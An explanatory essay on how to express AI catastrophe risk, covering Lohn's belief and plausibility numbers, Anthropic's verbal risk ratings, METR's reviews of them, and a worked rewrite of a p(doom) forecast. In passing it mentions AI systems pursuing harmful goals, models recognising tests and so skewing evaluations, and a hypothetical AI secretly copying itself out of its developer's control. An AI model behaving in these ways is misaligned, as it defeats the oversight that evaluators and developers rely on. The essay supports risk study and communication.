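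Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that ignorance dominates these estimates but would ask for more numbers. The brief, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates randomness from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Its main example is a six-sided die with three known sides, one with a star and two blank.

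| Quantity | Value for a star | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: how far the evidence supports it | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three known sides has a star |
| Plausibility: how far the evidence leaves it open | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely have no star |

Lohn would describe an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N the certainty that it will not, and I the expert's ignorance. The other quantities follow from these:

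Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% can hold very different views:

| Expert's view | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

Two experts could both estimate a 25% risk for different reasons. One claims to know everything relevant and regards the rest as chance, while the other has almost no evidence in either direction. A policymaker would want to know which expert gave the estimate, because more research could greatly change the second expert's answer. The number alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and the weather service's "equal chances" label had the same defect.

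The three numbers could also help explain why experts disagree. Lohn notes that the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could have had the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differed 250-fold. If the skeptics' view was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. But nobody asked them for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their Belief differed too.

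The method's main weakness is that its results depend on which rules the analyst chooses. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance, but another common rule splits it equally between the outcomes. That rule gives the star a chance of 5/12 instead of 1/3, and raises the mostly ignorant expert's probability from 25% to 50%. The analyst's choices matter even more when combining experts' views. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the analyst counts the rest of each view as ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the analyst counts it as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 0.042 and another gives 0.03. Lohn calls this variety of rules an important shortcoming.

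The extra numbers may not settle a decision either. If a precaution is worthwhile above a 2% risk, that threshold falls between the mostly ignorant expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7%. These numbers accurately reflect what the expert knows, but the person deciding still needs a single probability to compare with the threshold.

Lohn expects Belief and Plausibility to catch on because the words are already familiar, but cites no test with lay readers. The experiments on climate reports give reason to doubt that readers will understand familiar words as intended, because people read "very likely" differently from its official definition. A reader who hears that extinction has a Plausibility of 0.997 may well take it to be almost certain, when the number means only that almost no evidence rules it out. Lohn mentions that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" could motivate stronger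 policies, but those policies would rest on a misunderstanding if the numbers did so because people mistook them for probabilities.

Policymakers could adopt part of Lohn's proposal without the mathematics. They would still ask experts for a probability, then ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

### "Low" and "very low"

AI developers mostly use words rather than numbers to rate the risks of their own systems. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that its AI systems might act on harmful goals of their own. In August 2026 it raised its rating for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

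A verbal estimate such as "unlikely" doesn't imply more precision than anyone has, and a risk report also gives reasons for its estimates, which a bare p(doom) lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims, grades each one and lists ways it could be wrong. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

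Whether such claims together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If two independent pieces of evidence would each reduce even odds to a 20% chance, together they reduce them to about 6%. If both could be wrong for the same reason, the second may add very little. One of Anthropic's claims relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. According to the report, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which could undermine both claims.

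The independent evaluator METR has reviewed several of these ratings and has not always chosen the same word as Anthropic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", while METR (2025) agreed only that it was low. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from AI automating research as "very low", and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. Readers can't tell from the words alone whether "low" and "very low" are ten times apart or almost the same.

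Two assessors can call a risk low for different reasons. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The reason matters for forecasting, since a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on the company's internal report. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, gave the story the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", though "affirms" is rather strong for a best guess.

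In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the automation of research by models that existed on July 15. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

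Cotra (2026) complains more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. A developer could attach ranges to its grades, as W. E. Cooke attached error rates to his weather grades in 1906. Outsiders could then check the grades, at least on claims that later evidence settles, such as whether a model had hidden abilities.

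The experiments on wording also support putting a numerical range beside the word, since a glossary elsewhere in a 186-page report would probably help readers little. "Low risk" is harder to interpret than "unlikely" because it can refer to the probability, the harm or both. One skeptic in the 2023 project considered even a 1% chance of catastrophe a high risk. A developer that can't defend an exact estimate might still defend "low (below 1%)", and readers could then see whether METR's "low" means the same thing.

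### What a percentage needs beside it

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, one writer wants people who worry about AI to stop using the term p(doom) entirely. The writer complains that it can refer to several different disasters over any period. The podcaster Lex Fridman, for example, apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. The term has also become a sign of group membership that opponents find easy to mock. For general audiences, the writer recommends sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

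That sentence would fit a 0.1% risk as well as a 50% risk, so it can't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention. It may still be persuasive. According to one reply, ordinary people respond better to "bad things are likely" than to "bad things are 50% likely". The weather research mostly supports giving a number, though people can misread numbers on politically charged subjects.

Forecasters can keep the number and remove the ambiguity by stating the event and the deadline. A commenter on the forum also suggests splitting the estimate into the chance that advanced AI arrives and the chance of disaster if it does. The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that very powerful AI would arrive by 2100. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, their final estimates of 0.12% and 20% imply chances of about 0.13% and 23% once it exists.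 A single p(doom) from each side would not show that almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives.

Writing "1 in 5" beside "20%" might help readers who find percentages abstract. Ripberger and colleagues use this form for tornadoes, as in "1 in 50 days like today", but an AI catastrophe has no similar days to count, so readers may ask "one in five what?" The form probably matters more for very small chances, since the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the organizers of the 2022 tournament gave examples of rare events and asked for odds. Printing both forms takes little space, but nobody has shown that it helps readers understand an AI estimate.

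A range shows readers how firmly a forecaster holds an estimate, if it is clear what the range describes. "5% to 20%" could mean the spread of opinion among experts or one person's doubts about their own figure. In the flood and fire experiments, ranges did about as well as single figures at protecting a forecaster's credibility. A better reason to include ranges is that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies if one has better evidence behind it or more agreement among reasonable people. Narayanan and Kapoor take this argument from the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser.

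Forecasters can also add predictions about the next year or two, which people can score against what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of forecasting, as long as the milestones matter. They describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought performance on those exams would reveal little about AI's effects on the world.

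### Rewriting one estimate

In September 2026, CBS News reported in a headline that a researcher saw a "more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'". A forecaster could make that statement much clearer in six steps. The 10% and the ten-year deadline below come from Evan Hubinger's original post, and everything else is invented for illustration.

1. **Event.** The forecaster replaces the ambiguous "could kill" with "will kill".
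2. **Deadline.** Ten years from the post is September 2036.
3. **Number.** "More than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%. The forecaster writes "about 10% (1 in 10)" and adds the 90% chance that it won't happen, because adding the chance of no rain helped readers of weather forecasts.
4. **Condition.** The forecaster names a policy that would change the estimate and gives a second figure for it.
5. **Range and reasons.** The forecaster says how far off the estimate could be, and why.
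6. **Near-term test.** The forecaster predicts something that people can check soon, and commits to how each result would change the estimate.

The result might read:

> "If no major government requires outside safety tests of advanced AI before 2030, I think there is about a 10% chance (1 in 10) that AI will kill everyone by September 2036, and a 90% chance that it won't. If one does, I would say 5%. This is my own judgment, and evidence I haven't seen could move the 10% anywhere from 2% to 25%, mainly because nobody knows whether training will give AI harmful goals. I also see a 20% chance that by the end of 2027 an independent evaluator will confirm that an AI system secretly copied itself out of its developer's control. I will raise my 10% to 20% if that happens and lower it to 7.5% if it doesn't."

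Readers can check whether the last three sentences are consistent. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%

Suppose a forecaster promises to raise a risk estimate to 20% if a case is confirmed and to leave it at 10% otherwise. If the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance of a confirmed case, the estimate should already be 12%. Committing to the numbers in advance makes it harder to treat every event as confirmation of the forecaster's view.

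With the prediction about copying, people can score the forecaster in 2027 instead of waiting until 2036. Suppose a rival gives it a 2% chance. If a case is confirmed, the evidence would favor the forecaster by 10 to 1. If none is, it would favor the rival by about 55 to 45. Either result is evidence about which of them better understands how AI systems behave, and only indirectly about extinction.

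No headline will contain the whole statement, so the opening sentence has to make sense on its own. It includes the event, the deadline, the condition and the number, and an editor could shorten it to "1 in 10 chance AI kills everyone by 2036 without mandatory testing, researcher says". Some outlets would drop the condition, but readers who looked up the original could see what was missing.

### Where elections and weather are poor guides

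Research on how people read forecasts probably applies to AI better than research on how to improve forecasts. Someone who misunderstands a percentage in an election forecast may well misunderstand it in an AI forecast too. But rain forecasters learned from a record of forecasts and outcomes, which extinction forecasters lack however they word their estimates.

Experts also disagree far more about AI. In 2016 a newspaper could have printed Clinton's chance of winning under several assumptions about polling error, but no single adjustable number like that can capture how the outlooks of the skeptics and the concerned group differ. Averaging their estimates of 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, which was typical of neither group. Readers would learn more from seeing both estimates, with each side's main reason.

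An estimate of AI risk can also change the outcome it describes, because a warning could lead to rules that prevent a catastrophe. A rain forecast has no effect on the rain, and an election forecast has at most a small effect on the vote. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe without new rules and 2% with them, while a skeptic says 1% either way. If a government passes the rules and no catastrophe follows, the expert gave that outcome a 98% chance and the skeptic gave it 99%, so it barely favors the skeptic.

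Forecasters could abuse the same logic by crediting every safe year to precautions. A written condition limits that excuse, because anyone can check whether the rules passed. But the condition can't be "if nobody does anything", as another reader pointed out in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to divert it, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. An AI forecaster therefore has to name a specific measure, such as mandatory outside testing, and estimate the risk with and without it.
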